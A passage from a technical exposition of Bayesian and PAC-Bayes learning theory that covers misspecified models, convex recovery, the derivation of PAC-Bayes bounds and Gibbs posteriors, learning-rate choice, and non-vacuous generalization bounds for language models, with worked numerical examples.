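McLatchie and colleagues use the distinction to classify models. A misspecified model is trivially misspecified if some single parameter value predicts at least as well as every mixture, and non-trivially misspecified if some mixture predicts strictly better than every single parameter value. A misspecified model allows convex recovery if some mixture equals the true distribution. With log loss, if θ* exists, convex recovery is a special case of non-trivial misspecification, because that mixture has zero divergence from the true distribution and every single parameter value has positive divergence.

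| Case | Lowest P compared with lowest R | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified | Equal, both H(ν) | Coins 0.2 and 0.8, truth 0.8 |
| Trivially misspecified | Equal, both above H(ν) | Coins 0.2 and 0.8, truth 0.9 |
| Non-trivially misspecified, with convex recovery | Lower, at H(ν) | Coins 0.2 and 0.8, truth 0.7 |
| Non-trivially misspecified, without convex recovery | Lower, but above H(ν) | Bell curves of width one, truth a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom |

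Student's t distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. No mixture of bell curves of width one reproduces it exactly, though some mixtures come closer than any single one of those curves.

Convex recovery also has a meaning in betting. Larsson and colleagues cite a result of Zhang and co-authors that, for models with finitely many members, there is an e-variable whose logarithm has a positive expected value under the truth if and only if the truth is not a mixture of the members. A positive expected logarithm makes a bettor's wealth grow over repeated bets. So a bettor who knows that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time cannot make money grow by betting on single tosses against the two-coin model, even though neither coin in the model is right.

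Under this classification, R can be a tight bound on P even when the model is misspecified, although papers often treat a well-specified model as necessary. Morningstar and colleagues ask when the bound is tight and answer "If our model is well-specified", which is a sufficient condition for the minima to coincide. Masegosa concludes that Bayesian methods are not optimal for prediction unless the model is perfectly specified, but the lemma in the same paper requires only that no mixture beats θ*. Before introducing their classification, McLatchie and colleagues also write that a point mass at θ* minimises the divergence of the predictive distribution "only if the model is well-specified", but their own definition of trivial misspecification describes the exceptions.

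Convex models are the simplest case in which minimising the inferential risk also minimises the predictive risk. Suppose that the coin learner allows every probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of just the two end points. Any mixture of these forecasts is then already in the model. If the true probability is 0.9, the lowest R and the lowest P are both 0.362 nats, reached at θ = 0.8. The model is wrong, and its lowest risk is 0.037 nats higher than the risk of forecasting the true probability, but no choice of q can reduce that difference.

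A model doesn't have to be convex to have equal minima either. The two-coin model isn't convex, but its minima are equal when the truth is 0.9. van Erven and colleagues describe the requirement as convexity in the direction facing the truth. A model can have gaps or dents elsewhere, provided filling them in would not bring it closer to ν.

The class a model falls into can depend on the scoring rule. McLatchie and colleagues illustrate their classes with a linear regression that assumes Gaussian noise with known variance, and they use a kernel-based score instead of log loss. In their example of convex recovery, one coefficient is 2 or −2 at random for each observation, so an even mixture of two regressions matches the data exactly. In their example of trivial misspecification, the noise follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. They reason that heavier-tailed noise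 doesn't change what the coefficients mean.

With log loss, that second example is not trivial. If changing the coefficients shifts the prediction by d, in units of the model's noise, and e is the noise in the same units, the ratio is exp(d·e − d²/2). Its expected value is infinite for every nonzero d because the t distribution has such heavy tails. The model therefore fails the ratio test, and some mixture of regressions predicts better than the best single regression. So the minimisers of R and P can differ even when the coefficients keep their meaning.

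### Bell curves of the wrong width

A Gaussian example shows how the answer changes as the truth moves relative to a fixed model. Let the model be the normal distributions N(θ,1), with mean θ and variance 1, and let the truth be N(0,s²). The best single parameter is θ* = 0 for every s². Consider q = N(0,τ²), so that τ² = 0 is the point mass at θ*. Mixing adds the two variances, and the predictive distribution is N(0,1+τ²). The two risks are

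R = ½ ln(2π) + ½(s² + τ²)

P = ½ ln(2π(1+τ²)) + s²/(2(1+τ²))

R always increases with τ². The derivative of P with respect to τ² is (1 + τ² − s²)/(2(1+τ²)²), so P at first falls as τ² increases from zero if s² is above 1, and its minimum is at τ² = s² − 1. If s² is at most 1, P is lowest at τ² = 0. The table gives both risks, in nats, with no spread and with a spread of τ² = 3:

| True variance s² | R at τ² = 0 | P at τ² = 0 | R at τ² = 3 | P at τ² = 3 |
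|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.919 | 2.919 | 4.419 | 2.112 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 2.919 | 1.737 |
| 0.25 | 1.044 | 1.044 | 2.544 | 1.643 |

For s² = 4, the spread of τ² = 3 makes the predictive distribution N(0,4), which is the true distribution. This is convex recovery, and P reaches the entropy of 2.112 nats. The individual curves forecast much worse on average than the one centred at zero, so R is 1.5 nats higher. For s² = 0.25, the model is also wrong, and its best forecast has a risk 0.318 nats above the entropy of 0.726. Mixing cannot help because it widens a forecast that is already too wide.

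So far we have compared only normal choices of q. The ratio test covers all the others. Here p(x|θ)/p(x|0) = exp(θx − θ²/2), and its average under the truth is

E_ν[ p(x|θ)/p(x|0) ] = exp( θ²(s² − 1)/2 )

This is at most 1 for every θ exactly when s² ≤ 1. For θ = 1, it is 4.48 when s² = 4 and 0.69 when s² = 0.25. So when s² ≤ 1, no q has lower predictive risk than the point mass at zero.

van Erven and colleagues make the same calculation for truths that need not be normal. They require the truth to be sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², which means that E_ν[exp(t(x − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, where μ is the mean. If σ² ≤ 1, the best single curve, centred at μ, passes the test. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding, every distribution confined to an interval of width two has a variance factor of at most 1, so mixing never helps with such data.

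A single curve can predict best even when a mixture looks like the obvious remedy. Suppose that half the observations fall in a tight clump at −a and half in a tight clump at a. The average ratio is essentially cosh(aθ)·exp(−θ²/2), which is at most 1 for every θ exactly when a ≤ 1. If the clumps are at −0.9 and 0.9, a single bell curve of width one centred at zero therefore predicts better than any mixture, even though the data look nothing like that curve. If the clumps are at −2 and 2, a mixture predicts better.

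The test fails for any true distribution with variance above 1, as an expansion for θ close to μ shows. A variance below 1 does not guarantee that the test passes, because with heavy tails the average ratio can be infinite however small the variance is. When the ratio is infinite, putting some weight on distant parameter values improves the forecast, though perhaps by very little.

The same mechanism explains examples that look more complicated. Masegosa opens with a regression line that assumes less noise than the data contain. Spreading q over the line's intercept improves the forecast by widening the predictive distribution. Morningstar and colleagues keep the model N(θ,1), but their true distribution is a 30–70 mixture of two normal distributions, each with standard deviation 2, with centres 8 apart. Minimising the exact R leaves a divergence of 10.0 bits (about 6.9 nats) between the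 truth and the forecast, whereas minimising the exact P leaves none, because a q with two humps, each of variance 3, reproduces the truth.

### What "tight" can mean

Authors who call R a tight bound on P may have any of three different statements in mind, and these hold under different conditions.

The narrowest condition is that R(q) = P(q) for a particular q. A point mass satisfies this even in a badly misspecified model, but a spread-out q normally does not, even when the model is well specified. For example, the s² = 1 row of the Gaussian table has a gap of 1.182 nats at τ² = 3.

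Another statement is that min R = min P. Masegosa's condition determines whether it holds, which depends on the model and the truth but not on any particular q. If it holds, minimising R also minimises the predictive risk. Otherwise, even a learner who minimises R exactly has a predictive risk above the lowest available, by 0.807 nats per observation in the Gaussian example with s² = 4.

Jensen's inequality gives P(q) ≤ R(q) for every model and every q, so a small R guarantees a small P. However, R is never below L(θ*), the loss of the best single parameter, so an upper bound on R cannot guarantee a P below L(θ*). If R(q) is within 0.01 nats of its minimum, then P(q) is at most 0.01 nats above L(θ*), but it may still be far above min P. With s² = 4, no upper bound on R can guarantee a predictive risk below 2.919 nats, although some q has a predictive risk of 2.112 nats.

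A small P, however, does not guarantee a small R. If the true variance in the Gaussian example is 100, the q with the lowest predictive risk has τ² = 99, a predictive risk of 3.72 nats and an inferential risk of 100.42. A learner choosing between this q and the point mass at zero by inferential risk would choose the point mass, even though its predictive risk is 50.92.

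## How does PAC-Bayes turn training data into a bound on the risks?

The truth ν is unknown, so a learner must rely on the two empirical risks. If q is fixed before the data arrive, the empirical inferential risk R̂ₙ(q) equals R(q) on average, though it is too high on some samples and too low on others. Using the same data to choose q can bias this estimate, because the q with the lowest training loss is likely to be one whose training loss happens to be too low.

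Suppose each observation is a list of k measurements, modelled as independent and normal with variance one, and θ is the list of their k means. Suppose also that the true distribution is in the model. Minimising R̂ₙ puts all of q on the sample means. On average, the training loss of this q is k/(2n) nats below L(θ*), the loss of the best single parameter, and its loss on new data is k/(2n) nats above L(θ*). With k = 5,000 and n = 10,000, the training loss is on average 0.25 nats below L(θ*) and 0.5 nats below the loss on new data.

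The empirical predictive risk can fall arbitrarily far below the true predictive risk. Suppose the model contains bell curves of every centre and width, and q puts half its weight on one wide curve and half on a curve centred at the first observation. As the second curve narrows, its density at that observation grows without bound, and P̂ₙ falls towards minus infinity. On new data, the mixture's risk is at most ln 2 higher than the wide curve's, and hardly any lower.

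### What the guarantee looks like

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee has the form

Pr( R(q) ≤ R̂ₙ(q) + ε ) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here ξ is the failure probability, often 0.05, and ε is the margin. Leslie Valiant introduced this style of analysis in 1984.

Germain and colleagues trace PAC-Bayes to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson on a Bayesian estimator and to theorems that David McAllester published in 1999. McAllester's early bound covers losses between 0 and 1. As Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, state it, the margin is

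ε = √( ( KL(q‖r) + ln(1/ξ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 ) / (2n − 1) )

With n = 10,000, a KL divergence of 50 nats and ξ = 0.05, this is about 0.065. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The margin grows with the divergence of q from the prior r, so a model with a billion parameters can have a small margin if the data move q only a little.

In his 2007 monograph, Olivier Catoni developed bounds with an explicit learning rate β, which sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. The version below, from Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2016), also has a learning rate and does not require a bounded loss.

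### The proof

Just as R(q) is the average over q of the expected loss L(θ), R̂ₙ(q) is the average over q of the training loss L̂(θ).

The first step is a change of measure. For any function φ of the parameter,

E_q[φ(θ)] ≤ KL(q‖r) + ln E_r[e^φ(θ)]

To prove it when the last expectation is finite, reweight the prior by e^φ and rescale, which gives the distribution r_φ(θ) = r(θ)·e^φ(θ) / E_r[e^φ]. Writing out the divergence from q to r_φ yields

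KL(q‖r_φ) = KL(q‖r) − E_q[φ(θ)] + ln E_r[e^φ(θ)]

The inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative, and equality holds exactly when q = r_φ. Probabilists call this the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and Arindam Banerjee called it the "compression lemma" in 2006. It replaces an average over q, which the learner has not yet chosen, with an average over r, which is already fixed, and adds the KL divergence to the bound.

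Now take φ(θ) = βn·(L(θ) − L̂(θ)), the amount by which the training data flatter θ, multiplied by βn. The inequality becomes

βn·(R(q) − R̂ₙ(q)) ≤ KL(q‖r) + ln Z, where Z = E_r[ e^(βn(L(θ) − L̂(θ))) ]

So far the argument has not used probability over data sets. The inequality holds for every sample and every q. The learner cannot compute Z because L(θ) depends on ν. Z depends on the sample but not on q.

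The second step is Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/ξ times its mean with probability at most ξ. If it exceeded twenty times its mean more than a twentieth of the time, those occasions alone would push the mean above its own value. Hence Z ≤ E[Z]/ξ with probability at least 1 − ξ, where E[Z] averages over training sets. Taking logarithms and dividing by βn gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − ξ, for all q at once,

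R(q) ≤ R̂ₙ(q) + (1/(βn)) · [ KL(q‖r) + ln(1/ξ) + ln E[Z] ]

The last term divided by βn is the moment term, ψ = ln E[Z]/(βn). It depends on the prior, the truth, β and n, but not on q.

The third step makes E[Z] manageable. Since the prior does not depend on the data, we can average over data sets first and over θ afterwards. If the observations are independent, the average over data sets splits into n equal factors:

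E[Z] = E_r[ M(θ)ⁿ ], where M(θ) = E_ν[ e^(β(L(θ) + ln p(x|θ))) ]

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* that only this step uses independence. They use this to cover time series, in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Their simplified bound for time series includes a term that does not vanish as the series gets longer and that grows with the strength of the dependence.

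Because the bound holds for all q at once, the learner can choose q after seeing the data. If a guarantee instead held separately for each of 1,000 forecasters, with a 5 per cent chance of failure each, then on average 50 would have a misleading training score, and a learner who picks the lowest score may well pick one of them. The PAC-Bayes bound can fail only if Z is too large, and Z does not depend on which q the learner chooses. If Z is not too large, the bound holds for the Bayesian posterior, for a rough approximation to it and for a q found by trial and error.

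Since P(q) ≤ R(q) by Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side also bounds the predictive risk, with the same probability and again for every q.

### The Bayesian posterior as the minimiser

Only two terms of the bound contain q, so a learner who wants the lowest bound minimises

R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/(βn)

The change-of-measure inequality already contains the solution. Set φ(θ) = −βn·L̂(θ). The inequality then states that this objective is at least −ln E_r[e^(−βnL̂(θ))]/(βn), and the condition for equality identifies the minimiser:

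q(θ) ∝ r(θ) · e^(−βnL̂(θ)) = r(θ) · [ p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) ]^β

This is the Gibbs posterior, which equals the Bayesian posterior at β = 1. A smaller β gives the data less weight and keeps q closer to the prior. As β grows, q concentrates on the maximum-likelihood value. For the coin learner who has seen three heads in four tosses, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 16 to 1 at β = 1, 256 to 1 at β = 2 and 1.3 to 1 at β = 0.1.

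At β = 1, the minimum of the objective is

−(1/n) · ln E_r[ p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) ]

The expectation is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior and the model together assign to the whole data set. Germain and colleagues made this identity the centre of their paper, crediting earlier observations by Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald. In the coin example, the marginal likelihood is the average of 0.1024 and 0.0064, or 0.0544, and minus its logarithm divided by four is 0.728. The posterior has an empirical inferential risk of 0.610 and a KL divergence from the prior of 0.469 nats, so the objective is 0.610 + 0.469/4, which is also 0.728 up to rounding.

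Bayesians often choose between models by their marginal likelihood, and the identity gives this practice a PAC-Bayes interpretation. Germain and colleagues repeated a textbook exercise that fits polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term rises steadily with the degree, while the training loss drops sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards, so their sum is lowest at degree 3.

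But the model with the lower bound need not have the lower risk. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood evaluates the prior, whereas a forecaster uses the posterior. For the bell curves of width one and 10,000 observations averaging zero, a normal prior for the centre with standard deviation 1 gives a marginal likelihood about 100 times higher than one with standard deviation 100. A Bayesian would normally call that strong evidence for the narrower prior, yet the two posteriors, and therefore the forecasts, are practically identical. The wide prior has a lower marginal likelihood because it gives lower probability to the first few observations, before the data have located the centre.

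The exact posterior for a neural network usually can't be computed, so practitioners use variational inference, which minimises the same objective over a restricted family of q, such as independent bell curves for each weight. The usual objective in variational inference, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, is −n times ours at β = 1. For any q, our objective exceeds its unrestricted minimum by exactly KL(q‖posterior)/n, so the best member of the family is the one closest to the Bayesian posterior in that divergence. For example, an even split between the two coins scores 0.916, while the minimum is 0.728. The difference of 0.188 is a quarter of the 0.754 nats that separate the split from the posterior. The PAC-Bayes guarantee holds even when q approximates the posterior poorly, but the bound is higher.

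### When the bound is finite

The minimiser does not depend on the moment term, but the guarantee does. If ψ is infinite, the theorem is true and useless.

The quantity β·(L(θ) + ln p(x|θ)) has mean zero under ν, so by Jensen's inequality M(θ) is at least 1 and ψ is never negative. When β is small, ln M(θ) is roughly β²/2 times the variance of the loss. The moment term therefore measures how much the losses fluctuate, and the average over the prior gives extra weight to the parameter values whose losses fluctuate most.

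Bounded losses are the easy case. If the log loss of every parameter value stays within a range of width B, Hoeffding's lemma gives M(θ) ≤ e^(β²B²/8), and so ψ ≤ βB²/8. Shalaeva and colleagues use this constant. Germain and colleagues use one four times as large, because they allowed the deviation from the mean to range over an interval twice as wide as necessary. In one comparison they cropped the loss to the interval from 1 to 4, where the larger constant adds 4.5 nats at β = 1 and the smaller one adds 1.125.

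For the two coins, B = ln 4 = 1.386, so ψ at β = 1 is at most 0.240 nats, whatever the true bias. If the coin is fair, ψ is exactly ln 1.25 = 0.223. With four tosses and ξ = 0.05, the full bound on R is then 0.728 + 0.749 + 0.223 = 1.700 nats, while the true value is 0.916. The loss on any toss is at most 1.609 under either parameter value, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information. With 400 tosses, the bound exceeds the training loss by at most 0.232 nats.

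Log loss in general has no upper limit, and then the prior matters. Consider again the bell curves N(θ,1), with truth N(0,1) and a normal prior with mean zero and variance v. The model is well-specified and the prior conventional. A short calculation gives

M(θ) = e^(β/2) · (1+β)^(−1/2) · e^(β²θ²/(2(1+β)))

The exponent of the last factor grows with θ², and raising the factor to the power n multiplies that exponent by n. The average of this power over the prior is finite only if v·n·β² < 1 + β, so at β = 1 the prior variance v must be below 2/n. With the standard choice v = 1, the bound that the Bayesian posterior minimises is infinite for two or more observations.

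With n = 10,000, the posterior's inferential risk is typically only about 0.0001 nats above the lowest possible value. The infinity comes from the prior's distant parameter values, which have enormous expected losses, even though the posterior gives them essentially no weight. With β = 0.01, the moment term falls to 0.026 nats. Restricting the prior to values between −1 and 1 also makes the moment term finite, keeping it below 0.404 even at β = 1.

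A common way to allow unbounded losses is to assume that the losses themselves are sub-Gaussian, with some variance factor s². For the bound, we need

M(θ) ≤ e^(s²β²/2) for every θ to which the prior gives weight

If the same s works for all these values, then ψ ≤ s²β/2. A loss with range B satisfies the condition with s = B/2, which recovers the bounded case.

Germain and colleagues had stated the same result under a weaker assumption, with the fluctuations limited only on average over the prior. Morningstar and colleagues report that the proofs of this result and of a companion result for losses with somewhat heavier tails are incorrect, and they repair the sub-Gaussian case by imposing the condition on every θ. The mistake is to overlook that the n losses, which are independent once θ is fixed, all share the same θ when it is random. The average of M(θ)ⁿ is then not the nth power of the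 average of M(θ). Suppose M is 1 for 99 per cent of the prior and 2 for the rest. The logarithm of the average is 0.010, but with n = 100 the correct quantity, ln E_r[Mⁿ]/n, is 0.647.

The error affects a published comparison by Germain and colleagues, who computed their bounds for a synthetic regression with 20 inputs, a prior variance of 1/100 for each coefficient and an assumed noise variance of 2, and drew the curves up to a million observations. Shalaeva and colleagues later derived the exact moment term for this type of regression. With the experiment's settings and β = 1, that term is infinite once n exceeds 200, so the theorem does not support the curve that looked tightest beyond that point.

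### Choosing the learning rate

Take s = 1, which for a bounded loss corresponds to a range of two nats, together with KL(q‖r) = 50 and ξ = 0.05. The terms added to the training loss are

(50 + 2.996)/(βn) + β/2

and their total in nats is:

| Learning rate β | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.010 |

Under the sub-Gaussian estimate, the moment term contributes half a nat at β = 1, however much data there is. By Jensen's inequality, the exact ψ cannot decrease either as n grows with β fixed, because higher powers of M(θ) give increasing weight to the worst parameter values. So the margin can vanish with more data only if β shrinks, but the ordinary Bayesian posterior keeps β at 1.

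The best β for n = 10,000 is about 0.103, so β = 0.1 is nearly ideal. If the KL divergence stays the same, the best β and the resulting margin are both proportional to 1/√n. The table holds q fixed, but a learner who lowers β and minimises the new objective gets a more spread-out q, with a smaller KL divergence and a higher training loss.

The theorem holds for one β, which the learner must fix in advance. The best value depends on KL(q‖r) and therefore on the data, so picking it afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. The learner can instead list K candidate values beforehand and apply the theorem to each with failure probability ξ/K. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − ξ, and ln(1/ξ) becomes ln(K/ξ). With 20 candidates, β = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this change raises the bound by 0.003 nats.

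### Faster rates from singular learning theory

A margin of order 1/√n is pessimistic for well-behaved models, as the Gaussian posterior's excess of 0.0001 nats showed. This is partly because the moment term includes fluctuations in the loss of θ*. Those fluctuations affect every good parameter value alike, so they cancel when we subtract the loss of θ* from the loss of θ.

Wang and Yang bound this excess directly. They assume that the difference in loss between θ and θ* fluctuates less and less as θ approaches θ* in expected loss. In symbols, if D is the difference on one observation, they require

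E_ν[ e^(t(D − E_ν[D])) ] ≤ e^(t²·C·E_ν[D]/2)

for some constant C and all t close enough to zero. For a Gibbs posterior q whose learning rate is below 2/C, and below a second limit that depends on how far the condition extends, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ξ

R(q) − L(θ*) ≤ 2/( βn(1 − βC/2) ) · [ λ ln n + ln(2/ξ) + C₀ ]

where C₀ does not depend on n. The excess therefore falls like (ln n)/n at a fixed β.

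λ is the real log canonical threshold, a measure of model complexity from Watanabe's singular learning theory. Roughly, it describes how quickly the prior weight on nearly optimal parameter values shrinks as "nearly" becomes stricter. With d parameters, λ is d/2 in a regular model and never larger in other models. It is smaller when many parameter values are equally good. For the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights, the pairs with the correct product form a curve. Only movement off the curve changes the network's output, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

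Wang and Yang calculate λ for matrix completion, in which a learner fills in a large table from a few noisy entries by writing the table as a product of two thin matrices. For a table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns, a true rank of 1 and an allowed rank of 5, λ is 522.5 by their formula, while half the number of parameters is 2,525. For a class of ReLU neural networks, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that could represent the truth, however large the learner's network is.

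For the model N(θ,1) with truth N(0,s²) and a bounded range of θ, Wang and Yang's condition holds with C = 2s², and the learning rate β must be below 1/s². When the model is right, s² = 1, so the limit just excludes the ordinary posterior, which has β = 1. If s² = 4, β must be below 1/4. The condition also implies that the average of (p(x|θ)/p(x|θ*))^β is at most 1 for every permitted β. This is the ratio test for whether mixing helps, with the ratio raised to the power β. Lowering β can thus restore a fast rate for R in a model that fails the original test, although the convergence is still towards L(θ*) and not towards the lowest predictive risk.

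A learner can't compute this bound from training data alone, because λ, C₀ and C all depend on the truth. The theorem shows how fast the risk falls, but getting a numerical bound requires the earlier kind.

### Numerical guarantees for language models

For a large neural network, the KL divergence can easily exceed n, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples. Later work obtained tighter bounds for image classifiers by compressing the network.

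Compression enters through the prior. If the prior is discrete, a point mass at θ has a finite KL divergence from it, ln(1/r(θ)). The learner can fix a code for networks in advance and give each network a prior weight that halves with every bit of its description. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits then costs about 693 nats. With a loss of range B, the best β turns our theorem's margin into

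B · √( ( ln(1/r(θ)) + ln(1/ξ) ) / (2n) )

Here the learner may use the best β without paying for it, since each network's code length is known before the data arrive.

Language models add the problem of unbounded loss, because a model can give the next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved it by smoothing the forecasts. They mix the model's distribution with a uniform one over the vocabulary of V tokens:

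p̃(x) = (1 − α)·p(x) + α/V

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, this limit is 13.1 nats. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −ln(1 − α), which is 0.105 nats here. Smoothing is also a simple case of averaging forecasts, since p̃ is a mixture of the original forecast and a uniform one.

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as the independent observations, which makes n far smaller than the number of tokens. To compensate they trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, in a form that compresses drastically: training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the weights. The results, converted to nats per token, were:

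| | Guaranteed loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 small | 8.40 | 7.29 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 small | 49.05 | 3.01 |
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 10.83 |

The compressed model has a fairly tight bound but often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts far better, but its bound is vacuous.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, narrowed this gap by treating each token as an observation. Instead of assuming independence, they used an inequality that allows each token to depend on all the tokens before it, and they accounted for the variance of the loss. The model's complexity, c, is now its compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens. When the variance is small, the main part of the margin is proportional to c instead of √c, which makes the bound much tighter when c is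 well below one.

They tested the bound on the public Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, after rounding each parameter to four bits. They dropped the largest model because it no longer worked properly after rounding. In their illustrative calculation, with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, c is about 1/9. The bound then adds a margin of about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, while uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. Of the 1.8 nats, 1.2 come from c·ln V, just under 0.5 from smoothing, and the small remainder from rounding and the variance of the loss.

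The guarantee is narrower than the one for documents because it covers only new tokens drawn to follow the contexts in the training set, not new documents. Both guarantees apply to a single smoothed network rather than a distribution q over networks, so they cannot measure any benefit from averaging several networks.

Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss would remove the term that smoothing adds to the bound. That term shrinks more slowly than the main term as models grow more compressible. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same smoothing, a mixture with the uniform distribution, and the same ceiling on the loss.

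## How well does the ordinary Bayesian posterior predict when no parameter value is right?

The Bayesian posterior weighs parameter values by their total log loss on the data. Comparing any value θ with the best single parameter θ* gives

ln( q(θ*)/q(θ) ) = ln( r(θ*)/r(θ) ) + n·( L̂(θ) − L̂(θ*) )

where L̂ is the average training loss. The difference in the last bracket tends to L(θ) − L(θ*), so the odds against any worse value grow exponentially with n. This happens whether or not θ* describes the truth.

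Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but the learner allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8. The best forecast puts odds of 5 to 1 on 0.8, which gives a predictive risk of 0.611 nats, the lowest attainable. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the risk is 0.612. A tail would have given 0.913, so this early success is partly luck. The log odds in favour of 0.8 grow by 0.555 nats per toss on average, and after 14 heads in 20 tosses the odds are 65,536 to 1. The risk is then 0.639, the same as for θ = 0.8 alone, and further data will not bring it back to 0.611.

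### Why the gap closes at the wrong level

McLatchie and colleagues explain the concentration by noting that the posterior minimises R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/n. As n grows, the KL penalty vanishes and R̂ₙ(q) approaches R(q), which a point mass at θ* minimises in most regular models. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the theorems behind this argument, which date back to Berk (1966). Under regularity conditions, the posterior is approximately normal around θ* for large n, with variance proportional to 1/n.

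The bell curves N(θ,1) show what this does to the two risks. Let the truth be N(0,4) and the prior N(0,1). Averaged over data sets, the risks in nats are:

| Observations | Predictive risk | Inferential risk | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.266 | 3.419 | 1.153 |
| 1 | 2.788 | 3.669 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 2.947 | 3.130 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 2.924 | 2.943 | 0.020 |
| Limit | 2.919 | 2.919 | 0 |

The learner predicts best before seeing any data, because the prior's spread partly makes up for the model's narrow curves. The posterior's variance is 1/(n+1) whatever the data, so this spread soon shrinks towards zero. The lowest attainable predictive risk is 2.112 nats, reached with a spread of 3.

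The posterior is also too narrow for inference. The sample mean has variance 4/n, but the posterior's variance is about 1/n, so a nominal 95 per cent interval contains θ* only about 67 per cent of the time. Statisticians can correct the width with a "sandwich" posterior, a normal distribution whose variance matches the real variation of the estimate. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, compare how well the sandwich posterior, the ordinary posterior and a single estimate jointly forecast n new observations. For our bell curves and large n, their formulas give the single estimate a total loss 2.00 nats above that of θ*, the ordinary posterior 0.35 above, and the sandwich posterior 0.40 below. These differences do not grow with n, whereas the best mixture lowers the loss by 0.807 nats on every observation.

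### The guarantee that Bayes keeps

Suppose that a learner forecasts each observation before seeing it and then updates. Let qᵢ be the Bayesian posterior after i observations, with q₀ = r. The predictive probability of xᵢ is the marginal likelihood of the first i observations divided by that of the first i − 1. When we multiply these ratios, all but the last marginal likelihood cancel, so

Σᵢ −ln p_{qᵢ₋₁}(xᵢ) = −ln E_r[ p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) ]

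For the recorded sequence of three heads and a tail, the successive probabilities are 0.5, 0.68, 0.765 and 0.209, and their product is the marginal likelihood of 0.0544 that we found before.

As we saw, the right-hand side is also n times the minimum of the PAC-Bayes objective at β = 1:

min over q of { n·R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r) }

The sum of the successive log losses is therefore at most n·R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r) for every q and every data set. Now fix q in advance and average over data sets. Each xᵢ is new to the posterior qᵢ₋₁, so its expected loss is that posterior's predictive risk, and

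(1/n) · Σᵢ E[ P(qᵢ₋₁) ] ≤ R(q) + KL(q‖r)/n

Andrew Barron published a result of this kind for well-specified models in 1998. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that his proof does not require the model to be well specified. His bound also has no moment term. For the bell curves with a N(0,1) prior, the PAC-Bayes bound at β = 1 was infinite from the second observation on. With the best choice of q, Barron's bound puts the average predictive risk at most ln(n+1)/(2n) above L(θ*), which is 0.0005 nats for n = 10,000. However, his result holds on average over data sets, not with high probability on a single one.

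With 100 candidate models and equal prior weights, we can let q be a point mass on the best candidate. The KL divergence is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 observations, the learner's average loss is therefore at most 0.005 nats per observation higher than that candidate's, even if all 100 models are badly wrong.

The bound compares the learner with the best single candidate, not the best mixture, because its right-hand side contains R(q), which is never below L(θ*). Over 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the two-coin learner's total loss is on average at most ln 2 nats higher than the loss from always using θ = 0.8. The 5-to-1 mixture's loss would be 28 nats lower than that of θ = 0.8. A guarantee relative to the best mixture would require including mixtures in the model as candidates. For Gaussian regression, Grünwald and van Ommen note that this would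 mean allowing noise distributions with any number of Gaussian components, which they consider impractical.

The guarantee also covers an average over sample sizes, and the risk at the last sample size may be higher or lower than that average. With the diffuse priors that Lotfi and colleagues discuss, for instance, most of the excess loss comes at small sample sizes. To get a guarantee at one sample size, a learner can average the n posteriors q₀, …, qₙ₋₁. Since P is convex, the averaged posterior's predictive risk is at most the average of their predictive risks.

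### A regression in which single draws fail

Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which the posterior takes a long time to concentrate. Each observation has 50 inputs, and the outcome depends on the first four:

y = 0.1·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

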